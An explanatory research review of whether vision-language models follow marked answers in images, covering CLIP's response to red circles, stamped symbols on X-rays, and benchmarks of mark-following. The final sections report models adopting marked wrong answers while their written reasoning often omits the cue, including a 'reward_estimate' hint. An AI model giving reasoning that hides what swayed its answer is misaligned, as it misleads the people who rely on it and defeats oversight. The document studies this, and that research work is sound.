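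The random sample should come from the data that a model trained on, after all filtering. Few developers release this, so auditors would probably have to use open collections. LAION-2B would work for captioned images. For PDFs, Digital Corpora's *SAFEDOCS (CC-MAIN-2021-31-PDF-UNTRUNCATED)* offers nearly eight million complete files from a 2021 crawl, although Digital Corpora cautions that Common Crawl is a convenience sample of the web. Auditors should take only one page from each PDF, because pages of the same exam tend to have the same kind of mark. They should also give longer files a proportionally higher chance of selection, or pages from short files will be overrepresented.

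Next, a detector would screen the page images for possible marks, and people would check whatever it flagged. For each real mark, they would record whether it seems to have been made by a student, teacher, publisher or later reader, or is unclear, and whether the accompanying text states the marked answer.

Someone must then solve each question without seeing the mark. If the auditors use a VLM for this, they need to erase the mark or retype the question first. Otherwise a model that follows marks would pick incorrect answers that are marked, and the estimate of r would be too high.

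The number of marked questions they need depends on the precision they want. To estimate r to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, they need about

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r)/e².

If r is 0.85 and the margin is 5 percentage points, n is 196. In the earlier example of the pupil's worksheet, a model should keep its own answer at r = 0.80 but could choose either answer at 0.85, so a margin of 5 points is too wide to distinguish the two cases. A margin of 3 points is narrow enough, and requires 545 marked questions. Separate estimates for students' circles and teachers' ticks would each need a sample of about this size. Printed keys would need fewer questions, because 381 give a margin of one point if 99% of the keys' marks are right.

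Most of the auditors' work is finding those questions. The table shows how many random pages they would have to screen, assuming a perfect detector and one marked question per relevant page.

| True share of pages with a marked question | Pages for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Pages to estimate the share to within a fifth of its value | Pages to collect 545 marked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
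| 1% | 300 | 9,500 | 54,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 96,000 | 545,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 960,000 | 5,450,000 |

A hand-sorted sample the size of Maini and colleagues' is much too small to rule out millions of images with marked answers. If auditors checked 500 random images from LAION-2B and found no marked answers, the true share could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 12 million images.

A detector makes the larger samples practical. If 0.1% of pages have a marked question and the detector catches 90% of them, auditors would have to screen about 606,000 pages to collect 545 marked ones. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other pages, people would have to look at only about 6,600 flagged pages in total. Hugging Face's OCR model transcribed roughly five pages a second on one high-end chip, and at that speed the screening would take about 34 hours.

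The 10% of marked pages that the detector misses are harder to deal with. The detector probably misses faint pencil ticks more often than bold printed marks, and students' marks may be wrong more often than printed ones, so leaving out the missed pages could raise the estimate of r. Checking unflagged pages at random would hardly help, since only about one in 10,000 would have a mark. It would take less work to draw ticks and circles of varying faintness on clean worksheets, measure how often the detector finds each kind, and give more weight to the faint marks it does find.

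## What models have learned from marks in their training images

Models could have learned from marked answers even if these turn out to be very rare in training data. The best precedent is CLIP, OpenAI's image-text matching model. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) found that drawing a red circle on a photograph shifted CLIP's scores towards whatever was inside the circle, although OpenAI had not set out to teach it this.

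### How a circle steers CLIP

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, f(i), and the other turns a text into a list of the same length, g(t). The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

s(i, t) = f(i) · g(t) / (|f(i)| |g(t)|).

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images, adjusting it so that each image scored higher with its own caption than with other images' captions. CLIP can't write a reply, so anyone who wants an answer from it has to supply the possible answers as captions and compare their scores.

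To find a dog's right ear, for example, Shtedritski and colleagues made many copies of a photograph, each with a red circle in a different place. They used CLIP to score how well each copy matched the text "an image of the right ear of a dog" and took the circle in the highest-scoring copy as CLIP's answer. The copies differ only in the position of the circle, so the method would hardly beat chance if CLIP ignored circles.

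The usual alternative to drawing a circle is to crop the photograph around each candidate point. In one test, CLIP had to match names such as "beak" and "nape" to points on photographs of birds. It matched 58.2% of the names correctly with circles and 25.5% with crops, while random guessing gave 8.2%. On a second set with six kinds of animal, it got 53% to 68% right with circles and 24% to 38% with crops. Circles also did better when CLIP had to find the point on a grid, with 45.2% correct for the birds compared with 21.3% for crops.

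Some of this advantage comes from context, since a tight crop around a nostril hides the animal it belongs to. Comparing marks with each other removes this difference, because they all leave the rest of the picture visible. Across sizes and colours, circles averaged 33.5% on the bird names, arrows 28.3%, squares 24.1% and crosses 21.5%. Red circles averaged 36.4%, and circles in the other four colours averaged between 32.4% and 34.3%.

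Shtedritski and colleagues see the success of red circles as a sign that CLIP learned from people's habits. If circles worked only by standing out, purple should do better than red, because it is rarer in nature. Red's success is therefore evidence against that explanation, but its average lead over green was only about two points, while the results for red circles varied by about five points with size.

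Later work makes the preference for red look less like an accident. *Learning Visual Prompts for Guiding the Attention of Vision Transformers* (2024) used a computer to optimise markers for CLIP instead of relying on people's intuition. For one large version of CLIP, the optimised circle was solid red, and a red circle also emerged inside a marker that was supposed to be square. *FALIP* (2024) examined CLIP's attention heads, the components that control how much each part of an image draws on the others, and found that some were particularly sensitive to red circles. Exaggerating their response made CLIP over 4% more accurate, on average, at finding objects from descriptions. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) examines CLIP's tendency to overlook off-centre objects. Drawing a red circle around an off-centre dog brought dog-related concepts back into CLIP's representation of the image.

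### How rare the circles were

Shtedritski and colleagues did not have CLIP's full training data, so they searched YFCC15M, an open subset of it. They trained a classifier to detect drawn marks, ran it on six million images and checked the 10,000 highest-scoring ones by hand. They found 70 with marks, about 0.001% of the six million. At the same rate, CLIP's 400 million images would include about 4,700. The true number could be higher, because the classifier probably missed some marks and other sources may contain more.

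The captions suggest how CLIP could have learned from these images. One picture has a highlighted room, and its caption explains that a club meets there. The highlight shows which room the caption is about, so a model that uses it can pick out the right caption more easily.

The marks in the 70 images only partly match CLIP's preferences. Most were circles (73%) and most were red (65%), the shape and colour that worked best. But the marks that weren't circles were all rectangles, even though arrows worked better than squares, and yellow was the second most common colour but worked worst. With so few images, and a classifier that may detect some shapes more easily than others, neither the matches nor the mismatches are strong evidence. A direct test would remove the marked images from a training set, train CLIP again and see whether circles still steered it. Shtedritski and colleagues did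 not do this, so the link to the training data remains an inference.

The researchers' comparison of models provides some indirect support. On the bird names, CLIP's accuracy rose from 19.1% with its smallest image network to 58.2% with its largest at high resolution, while its accuracy at ordinary image classification rose by only about a fifth. Models trained on 15 million pairs never got above 25%, even with a large image network. The researchers conclude that learning from such rare examples takes a large model and a lot of data. But larger models may also just be better at recognising napes and beaks, and the comparison does not separate that ability from learning from rare examples.

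OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, was trained on more data than OpenAI's model of the same size but scored 33.9%, compared with 47.9% for OpenAI's. Its training set, LAION-2B, contains two billion image-text pairs. Shtedritski and colleagues suspect that LAION's makers filtered out marked images by favouring attractive ones. If so, the content of the data mattered more than its quantity, but nobody has counted the marks in both collections.

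These results make it more plausible that training data contains enough completed worksheets for the worksheet hypothesis to hold. A share of 0.001% is a tenth of the lowest share considered in the audit calculations above, so an audit could find almost no completed worksheets without ruling out the hypothesis. However, CLIP only had to learn that captions tend to describe the circled thing, and learning that a circled answer is correct may take more examples.

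### Circles around people

According to Shtedritski and colleagues, news outlets often use red circles to pick out criminals or missing people. The researchers tested whether CLIP had also learned this association, using 1,000 computer-generated faces and 1,352 people cropped from ordinary photographs. CLIP had to choose among positive descriptions such as "honest man", neutral ones such as "man", and criminal ones such as "thief".

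With a red circle, the largest model chose a criminal description for 80.9% of the faces, up from 63.9% without one, and for 47.9% of the people in photographs, up from 29.8%. The rate rose in all four models whose image network was a Transformer, by 10 to 17 points for the faces and 18 to 32 points for the photographs. In a fifth model, with an older kind of image network, it fell by 5 points for the faces and rose by 4 for the photographs. The high rates without circles show that CLIP's descriptions of people were already unreliable, but they can't explain the increase.

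There is much less evidence on "missing person". It comes from a single photograph of a man and a woman. Circling either of them raised the ranking of "missing person" and "murderer". Shtedritski and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training data included police footage and missing-person reports with people marked on them, but they could not check this.

Another of their results fits the idea that web circles are often drawn around people. When CLIP had to find whatever a phrase described, circles beat crops by 58.6% to 43.5% on people but only by 39.9% to 39.0% on other things. The two methods used different versions of CLIP, which could explain some of the gain, though it's less clear why that would help mostly on people.

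The test with criminal labels is the closest the CLIP experiments come to showing that a model treats marked answers as correct. The circle directed CLIP to a face and also changed which judgement about the person scored highest, just as the hypothesis says that circling an answer changes how a model judges it. The researchers reported this test only for red circles, so it is unclear whether a blue square would have the same effect.

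### How well recent VLMs read marks

CLIP dates from 2021 and can only score image-text pairs. *VP-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 VLMs that answer questions, using 38,932 multiple-choice questions about marked images. The marks came in eight shapes and 355 variants of colour, thickness and style. Some questions were about whether there was a mark, how many there were, or where they were. Others were about what a mark referred to, such as whether a red box was around a window sill or a set of drawers.

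On average, the models were right 85.6% of the time about whether a mark was present and 84.0% about its location, but only 70.2% about what it referred to, compared with 84.3% for people. The best model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, scored 80.5% and GPT-4o scored 67.7%. Failing to work out what a mark refers to could protect a model from wrong marks, since it can't follow a circle without knowing which option is circled.

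For worksheets, the shape of the mark matters. Xu and colleagues tested two strong open models with and without a sentence in the prompt that explained the kind of mark. The table shows accuracy across all question types for the marks most like those on a worksheet.

| Mark | Worksheet counterpart | InternVL3-78B, unexplained | Explained | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, unexplained | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
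| Oval | Circled answer | 92.5% | 95.8% | 82.8% | 92.8% |
| Scribble | Untidy pencil mark | 76.5% | 80.9% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Filled patch | Highlight or filled bubble | 50.8% | 80.0% | 41.4% | 68.7% |

People who upload a worksheet seldom explain its marks, so the figures for unexplained marks are more relevant. They suggest that these models read a neat circle much better than a highlight. The comparison with highlighting is loose, because the patches covered parts of photographs, whereas a highlighter leaves printed text readable. Xu and colleagues attribute such differences to how often each kind of mark appears in training data, but they did not count the marks.

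They also compared LLaVA-1.5, an older open VLM, with ViP-LLaVA, a version whose developers added marked images during fine-tuning. They conclude that simply training on marks has no clear benefit. With 7 billion parameters, ViP-LLaVA was better at perceiving marks, by 73.0% to 64.3%, but with 13 billion it was about 7 points worse. On the six practical tasks, such as reading emotions or medical images, the smaller ViP-LLaVA did better than LLaVA-1.5 on four and the larger one did better on all six. Each model used the style of mark it perceived best, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. Still, the extra training may have taught the model to use marks as well as to perceive them.

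Small changes in a mark can also affect a model's answers. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, asked nine VLMs questions such as which of two marked points was closer to the camera. They compared 16 alternative styles with a small red circle and found that the style could shift accuracy by up to 21 percentage points on the same questions. Changing the markers from red to blue moved Gemini 2.5 Flash ahead of Llama 4 Scout on judging depth. Feng and colleagues suggest that some models may have overfitted to the marker colours in their training data or in the benchmark. But changes in size and label position usually mattered more than colour. No style was best for every model, so CLIP's preference for red circles doesn't seem to be a general rule among newer VLMs.

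### Symbols stamped on chest X-rays

To show that marks in the training data cause a habit, researchers have to control the marks. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, did this with a collection of 227,835 chest X-rays. They assigned a symbol to each of five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs.

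Palepu and Beam stamped symbols on 90% of the training images. In nine out of ten of these, the symbols matched the patient's conditions, so an image of a patient with an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs carried the symbols for both. The other stamped images carried the symbols for every condition the patient did not have. Palepu and Beam then trained a standard classifier to predict the five labels and a CLIP-style model to match each image with the radiologist's written report, using the same type of image network for both. They trained a second copy of each model on unstamped images for comparison.

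They tested on 234 X-rays from another collection, which three radiologists had labelled by consensus. In one version, the symbol for a condition appeared on every image of a patient who had it. In the switched version, it appeared only on images of patients without the condition. The table shows the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the model always ranks the two the wrong way round.

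| Model | Training | No symbols | Matching symbols | Switched symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Standard | Stamped | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Standard | Stamped, then clean | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP-style | Clean | 0.749 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| CLIP-style | Stamped | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| CLIP-style | Stamped, then clean | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

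The standard classifier's predictions almost always matched the symbols, even when the symbols were wrong. On images without symbols, it performed as well as the classifier trained on clean images, so it had learned to classify the X-rays themselves but relied on the symbols when they were present. An ordinary test on unmarked images would not have revealed this reliance.

Even an ideal reader would do badly with switched symbols, because symbols in training were usually right. The symbol for a condition was on 81% of training images with the condition and 9% of those without it, so its presence should multiply the odds of the condition by 9 and its absence should divide them by about 4.8. If we treat the conditions separately and assume that the evidence in the X-rays follows bell curves, an ideal reader as good at reading X-rays as the clean classifier would have an AUC of about 0.28 with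 switched symbols. The standard classifier had an AUC of 0.001, which is far lower, so it relied on the symbols much more than their reliability justified. We would expect this because a stamped symbol is highly available, in the sense used earlier.

The CLIP-style model relied on the symbols less. It was also worse at reading X-rays, and an ideal reader with its weaker evidence would score only about 0.02, while the model scored 0.165. Palepu and Beam think the written reports protected it, because they contain much more detail than five yes-or-no labels. The protection might disappear on worksheets if the text beside them is just "The answer is B", which is much closer to a label than to a radiologist's report.

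Palepu and Beam then trained the models further on about 2,200 clean images. The standard classifier's AUC with switched symbols rose only from 0.001 to 0.012, probably because the clean images had no symbols, so the additional training didn't penalise the classifier for relying on them. Training on more unmarked exercises might similarly fail to stop a VLM from following marked answers.

The CLIP-style model recovered much more, from 0.165 to 0.648, though a copy that had never seen symbols in training reached 0.819 after the same further training. The comparison with the standard classifier wasn't entirely fair, because the CLIP-style model got a new output layer for this stage, while the standard classifier kept the one that had learned to connect symbols with conditions. Some of the CLIP-style model's recovery may be due to the new layer.

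*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes a way to counteract shortcuts during training. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher network on a small set of clean images, then trained a student network on a large set with artificial shortcuts while making it match the teacher's predictions at several layers. In many of their tests, the student did about as well as a model trained on clean data. So a model can learn from corrupted images without relying on the shortcut, if another part of its training counteracts it.

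Real X-rays can also contain a kind of mark. Doctors fit a chest drain after diagnosing a collapsed lung, so a drain in the image, like a teacher's tick, shows that somebody has already made a judgement. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) reports that all six CLIP-based models tested did worse on images without drains. For *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal layers of one such model. The final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a small gap. The labels were also unreliable. The researchers inspected five images labelled as having no drain, and three had one.

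### Surgical ink on photographs of skin

Clinicians sometimes outline a suspicious spot on the skin in ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested how these markings affected a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. Winkler and colleagues photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas before and after adding violet ink, then cropped the ink out of the marked photographs.

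The classifier correctly identified 84.1% of the harmless moles without ink but only 45.8% with it, as false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Cropping the images reduced false alarms to 3, fewer than without ink, so it must have removed other distractions as well.

The classifier detected 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it. The AUC fell from 0.969 to 0.922, so the classifier still ranked most melanomas above most harmless moles. The ink mainly raised the scores of marked lesions, which pushed many harmless ones over the threshold. A mark on a worksheet could distort the ranking more, because it would raise only one option's score.

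Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common on melanomas in the classifier's training set of more than 120,000 images. This is plausible, but they did not report a count. Their heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influence a prediction, pointed to the ink as the cause of the false alarms. *CAMEO* (2026), which uses a different heat-map method on skin images, warns that its method responds strongly to any sharp, high-contrast edge. The paired photographs are better evidence than the heat maps because they show the same mole with and without ink.

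Seven years later, researchers still lack a count of how often ink accompanies melanoma in the training images, which would settle the question. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, checked all 25,331 images in ISIC 2019, a widely used public collection, and found ink on 621, or 2.5%. They did not break the figure down by diagnosis, but they kept the original file names, so others could match the inked images to the diagnoses and calculate how often ink accompanies melanoma, the counterpart of r. The result would apply to ISIC 2019, but not necessarily to the training data for the classifier that Winkler and colleagues tested.

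### From classes and captions to answers

The CLIP and X-ray experiments each cover a different part of the worksheet hypothesis. CLIP learned to connect a circle with whatever is inside it, such as a beak or an ear, but a caption about a circled beak doesn't answer a question or identify anything as correct. The X-ray classifier learned to rely on symbols more than on the X-ray itself. However, each symbol always stood for the same condition, so the classifier didn't need to determine what a mark referred to.

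A circled answer requires both abilities. The circle may be around B on one question and D on the next, so the model has to read the letter inside and then treat it as correct. This general rule may be harder to learn than a link between one symbol and one disease, but it would be useful on many more pages because it works for any subject and any letter.

Question-answering models could inherit CLIP's sensitivity to circles, because many VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5, use an image encoder taken from CLIP. The language model may therefore receive a strong signal about the circled region even before it is trained on any worksheets, though it would still have to learn what the circle means.

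Irrelevant visual cues can mislead VLMs that answer questions. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) identified 124 types of misleading association from GPT-4o's errors on real images and used them to build 1,364 multiple-choice questions. The cues were not marks on answers. The researchers also worked backwards from errors without changing the pretraining data, so the result does not show where the associations came from.

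Their fine-tuning experiment is more informative about generalisation, the third link in the hypothesis. Training on synthetic examples of many misleading cues raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the improvement extended to types of cue not in the training examples. The models seem to have learned to ignore such cues in general. The worksheet hypothesis requires the reverse, that models which learn to rely on some marks also rely on others. Researchers could test this by training a VLM on printed answer keys with the correct letters in bold, then showing it worksheets with wrong answers circled in pencil.

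## Tests that mark one answer option in the image

To test for mark-following, researchers show a model a question with one option already marked and compare its answer with the one it gives on a clean copy. If m is the marked option, the strength of mark-following is

P(model chooses m on the marked copy) − P(model chooses m on the clean copy).

Lim and Lee appear to have run the first test of this kind on multiple-choice questions. Their paper has also circulated as *Measuring Visual Sycophancy in Multimodal Models*.

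### Four models in 2024

Lim and Lee took questions from MMLU, which tests factual knowledge and calculation and has four options per question, and Social IQa, which covers everyday social situations and has three. For each question, they made one unmarked image and one for each option, with that option marked. The images were 560 by 640 or 800 by 600 pixels. On MMLU, the mark was a filled bubble with coloured text. On Social IQa, it was either a filled bubble with yellow highlighting or, in the format that imitated a web page, a light blue highlight.

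This table averages their results over the marked options. Shifts are in percentage points.

| Test and mark | Model | Shift towards marked option | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, bubble and coloured text | Gemini 1.5 Flash | +36.9 | 73.0% | 55.2% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | +15.5 | 72.1% | 66.8% |
| | Claude Haiku | +12.8 | 64.0% | 60.0% |
| | LLaVA-1.5 | −0.2 | 50.2% | 50.0% |
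| Social IQa, blue highlight | Gemini 1.5 Flash | +31.9 | 73.4% | 63.8% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | +9.2 | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| | Claude Haiku | +9.3 | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Social IQa, bubble and yellow highlight | Gemini 1.5 Flash | +31.1 | 76.6% | 62.5% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | +11.4 | 82.7% | 76.9% |
| | Claude Haiku | +53.3 | 76.0% | 44.3% |

Gemini 1.5 Flash followed marks in every format. It chose C on 27.75% of clean MMLU questions and on 72.73% of those with C marked, while its accuracy fell from 73.02% to 49.84%. The overall fall understates the harm on questions where C is wrong, because it also covers questions where C is right and the mark can help. If C was right on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that Gemini answered about a third of the other questions correctly with C marked, compared with at least 64% on clean copies.

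Lim and Lee found only a small, statistically insignificant shift in LLaVA's answers. The probabilities it gave to the answer letters did change, but mostly in favour of D, whichever option they had marked. LLaVA could read at least some of the questions, since it got half of them right, but it may not have been able to tell which option the mark belonged to. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 often misperceived marks. It is unclear whether Lim and Lee used that version, because they name it in their blog post, *biasing vlm response with visual stimuli*, but name the larger 13-billion-parameter version in their paper.

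### Why the format matters

Claude Haiku's results depended heavily on the format. Its answers shifted towards the marked option by an average of 9.3 points with a blue highlight and 53.3 points with a filled bubble and a yellow highlight. When Lim and Lee marked C in the second format, it chose C every time. Claude Haiku was right on 44.3% of the marked Social IQa copies, not far above the exactly one third that a model would get right by always choosing the marked option.

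Claude Haiku may have learned narrower rules than "marked options are correct", since that general rule should have led it to follow any mark it could see. One rule might apply to a filled bubble with a highlight, which resembles a completed answer sheet, but not to a blue highlight on a web page. The bubble can't be the whole explanation, though, because the marks on MMLU also included one and moved the model by only 12.8 points. Perhaps the yellow highlight was harder to overlook. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the bubble, the colour and the page layout all changed between the two Social IQa formats.

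Lim and Lee conjecture that the web-page format is common in training data. If frequency alone determined which highlights models follow, they should follow blue highlights more than yellow ones. In this comparison, Gemini followed both about equally, and the other two models followed the blue highlights less. This is only weak evidence against a simple frequency effect, because we don't know how common either format is.

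Testing the worksheet hypothesis with only one kind of mark can give a very misleading estimate. An experimenter who had tried only blue highlights would have concluded that Claude Haiku was fairly resistant.

### Problems with the experiment

Lim and Lee write in their abstract that they showed models marked versions of questions the models had first answered correctly. But accuracy on the clean MMLU questions was only 50% to 73%, so the published percentages must include many questions that the models got wrong. Some of the shift towards marked options may therefore come from the mark changing the models' guesses, and the averages don't show how much.

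Lim and Lee don't state how many questions they used. Claude Haiku's percentages are all whole numbers, which would fit a sample of 100. With that many questions, its shifts of 4 and 6 points on MMLU when A and B were marked would be net changes of 4 and 6 answers. Those could easily be chance, but its shifts of 42 to 65 points with yellow highlighting are too large for that.

The published results also contain some errors. Claude Haiku's MMLU answer percentages add up to only 90% to 95%, perhaps because some replies contained no usable answer. The paper lists LLaVA's shift with D marked as a fall of 1.1 points, but the percentages show a rise of 1.1. These errors don't change the main result for Gemini, a shift of at least 22 points in all ten marked conditions.

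Finally, the images were clean digital renderings. A photographed worksheet also has handwriting, shadows, crossings-out and sometimes more than one person's marks. These could make the marks harder to read, and so less likely to sway the model's answer, but they could also make the page look more like the completed worksheets in the training data.

### Letters, positions and changes that should not matter

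On MMLU, marks on C and D generally had larger effects than marks on A and B. Models often prefer certain letters or positions, so this difference may have little to do with the marks. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) built 63,894 questions that asked models to match a picture, such as a photograph of a bird, with one of four descriptions. They made easy, medium and hard versions by varying how similar the wrong descriptions were to the right one, and spread the correct answers evenly across the four options.

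To separate the effect of letters from that of positions, the researchers labelled the options from top to bottom as A, B, C, D in one version and D, C, B, A in another. A model biased towards the letter A will choose the first option in one version and the last in the other, while a model biased towards the first position will switch from A to D. On the hard bird questions, LLaVA-1.5-13B chose A nearly three times as often as A was right, whether A came first or last. InternVL2.5-8B had only a moderate bias towards A. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was biased towards C in the usual order and towards D when D came first. All three were fairly balanced on easy questions.

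Comparing marked and clean copies, as Lim and Lee did, removes a preference that is the same on both, but not an interaction between the preference and the mark. A mark might be enough to tip a model towards a letter it already often chooses, but not towards one it rarely chooses. Researchers should therefore mark each option in turn, rotate the order of the answers, and repeat the test with the letters reversed. A question with four options, shown in four orders with one clean and four marked copies of each, needs 20 images, or 40 with the reversed letters included.

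The correct answers also need to be spread evenly across the options. Claude Haiku chose C on every Social IQa question with C marked in yellow and scored 44%, so C must have been correct on 44% of the questions, rather than the third an even spread would give. A mark on C was therefore on the correct answer more often than a mark on A or B.

Overall accuracy can also hide most of the changes in a model's answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SystemOneBias*, reordered the answer options for Qwen3.8-27B, which changed 24.19% of its answers but lowered its accuracy by only 0.21 points, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Adding irrelevant background text changed an average of 14.9% of answers in five general-purpose VLMs. A mark on a worksheet may therefore change an answer for reasons unrelated to the mark's meaning. A useful control would put the same circle where it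 doesn't indicate an answer, such as around the question number, and count how many answers change.

Some models also change their answers when asked the same question again. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, dealt with this by sampling ten answers per question, with and without a misleading hint. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly more than half the time without the hint. This is better evidence that a model can solve a question than one correct answer, which may be a lucky guess.

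### Hints, asterisks and thicker boxes

Balasubramanian and colleagues compared cues in text and images using 100 questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera. They made two versions of each question, one with the cue favouring the correct answer and the other with it favouring the wrong one. There were three kinds of cue in each medium:

- In the text, they added a written hint, put asterisks around an option's letter, or swapped the order of the options.
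- In the image, they wrote a hint on the picture, thickened the box around one object, or swapped the objects' left and right positions.

The asterisks most resemble a tick beside an answer, but they were in the typed question, so the test didn't show whether models would treat a drawn mark the same way.

The researchers measured the effect of each cue by the accuracy gap, meaning accuracy with helpful cues minus accuracy with misleading ones. For N pairs,

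accuracy gap = (a − b)/N,

where a is the number of pairs the model gets right only with the helpful cue, and b is the number it gets right only with the misleading one. They tested whether a gap could be chance using McNemar's statistic, (a − b)²/(a + b). If a is 20 and b is 5 out of 100 pairs, the gap is 15 points and the statistic is 9, well above the usual threshold of 3.84.

The gap can be read as the share of questions on which a model follows the cue. Suppose this share is f, and the model otherwise answers as if the cue were absent, with accuracy p. Its accuracy is f + (1 − f)p with helpful cues and (1 − f)p with misleading ones, so the gap is f. Real models may not behave this simply, but this explains why the measure is useful even when p is low.

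Balasubramanian and colleagues tested twelve vision-language models. The four trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, which included o4-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, had smaller gaps than the other eight. These four also differed from the rest in size and developer, so their training may not explain the smaller gaps.

In one condition, the researchers put 25 solved examples in the prompt, with the cue always favouring the correct answer. This imitates on a small scale what the worksheet hypothesis describes, since the model is shown marked answers that are reliably right and then one that is wrong. The examples increased the gaps for the models trained by reinforcement learning, but caused no statistically detectable increase for the others. However, learning from examples in a prompt does not require any change to a model's weights, and it may work quite differently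 from learning during training. Balasubramanian and colleagues list the lack of controlled training on biased data among the study's limitations.

### Following marks in 2026

The newest test, by Rahimiakbar and colleagues in November 2026, avoids some of the problems with Lim and Lee's. They tested four open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and kept only questions that each model had answered correctly without cues. They added image marks, a written hint or both, in helpful and misleading versions. In further conditions, one cue favoured the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The marks and hints differed in how noticeable and informative they were, so the researchers draw no general conclusion about whether images or text have more influence.

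The table gives results for misleading cues on coloured polygons and recoloured photographs. The numbers in brackets show how often the model's reasoning mentioned at least one cue when it chose the endorsed wrong answer.

| Task | Model | Questions | Followed marks alone | Followed marks and hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 (4) | 49 (43) |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 (6) | 24 (24) |
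| | InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 (27) | 33 (33) |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 15 (8) | 16 (5) |
| Photographs | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 (0) | 57 (7) |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 (0) | 8 (6) |
| | InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 (0) | 27 (13) |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 26 | 8 (1) | 24 (1) |

Qwen3.5-9B chose the marked wrong answer far less often than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B on both tasks. On 26 of the 48 polygon scenes, its reasoning mentioned the marks but it still avoided the marked wrong answer, so its resistance did not come only from failing to notice them. The models solved different sets of questions, but that alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. In every row, adding the written hint made models follow the cues more often, and Qwen3.5-9B then followed them on half the polygon scenes.

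Keeping only correctly answered questions doesn't guarantee that the model knew the answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 50 of the 100 clean polygon scenes, which had five options each. If it knew some answers and guessed evenly on the rest, about 12 of its 50 correct answers were lucky guesses. Even if it followed the marks on all 12, it must have followed them on 32 of the 38 it knew. So guessing can't explain most of the effect.

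On all 100 scenes, the same model got 91 right with helpful marks and 4 right with misleading ones.

The commercial models' results varied more between tasks than the open models' did. Given both misleading marks and a misleading hint, Claude Haiku 5.5 switched on 15 of 36 polygon scenes and only 2 of 49 photographs, but on 19 of 21 questions comparing artistic styles or the similarity of images. GPT-6 Luna switched on 12 of 34, none of 48, and 19 of 22. The style and similarity questions had only two options, and their right answers may be less clear than the colour of an object. The models may have followed the cues there because they were less sure of their own answers, which would be consistent with the Bayesian formula. But Rahimiakbar and colleagues did not measure this, and the samples are small. Their commercial tests also combined marks with a hint every time, so they don't show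 the effect of marks alone.

In another experiment, they showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 recoloured photographs with both misleading cues, and it got none right. They then started each reply with the answer the model had given for the clean copy. It kept that answer all 50 times, and 38 of the answers were right. The model dropped the option the cues pointed to as readily as it had adopted it, so marks may have no special influence on it. However, a model may be unlikely to contradict the opening words of its reply, whatever the image shows.

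Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested whether it matters if a hint is in the image or the text, using four Qwen models and mathematics problems shown entirely as images. Most hints worked about equally well in either place. The exception was a subtle hint that imitated a programmer's debugging message, with "reward_estimate = B". In the prompt, it had too little effect on most models to analyse further, but it had a measurable effect when written on the image. On the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, another subtle version also worked only in the image, while a more explicit one worked in both places. A circle around an answer is also subtler than a sentence stating it, so tests that put hints in the prompt may underestimate the effect of a mark on the page.

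### When models mention the mark

Cue acknowledgment means the model says in its written reasoning that a mark or hint influenced its answer. A teacher who reads "the circled option is B, so the answer is B" can spot the problem, but the error is much harder to catch if the model gives a convincing derivation of B and never mentions the circle.

Balasubramanian and colleagues looked at pairs where a model was right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one. They had GPT-4.1 classify the model's reasoning as relying on the cue, mentioning but dismissing it, or never mentioning it. The models trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged cues much more often than the others, which almost never did. But even the models trained this way acknowledged visual cues less often than textual ones, and hardly ever mentioned a box's thickness or an object's position.

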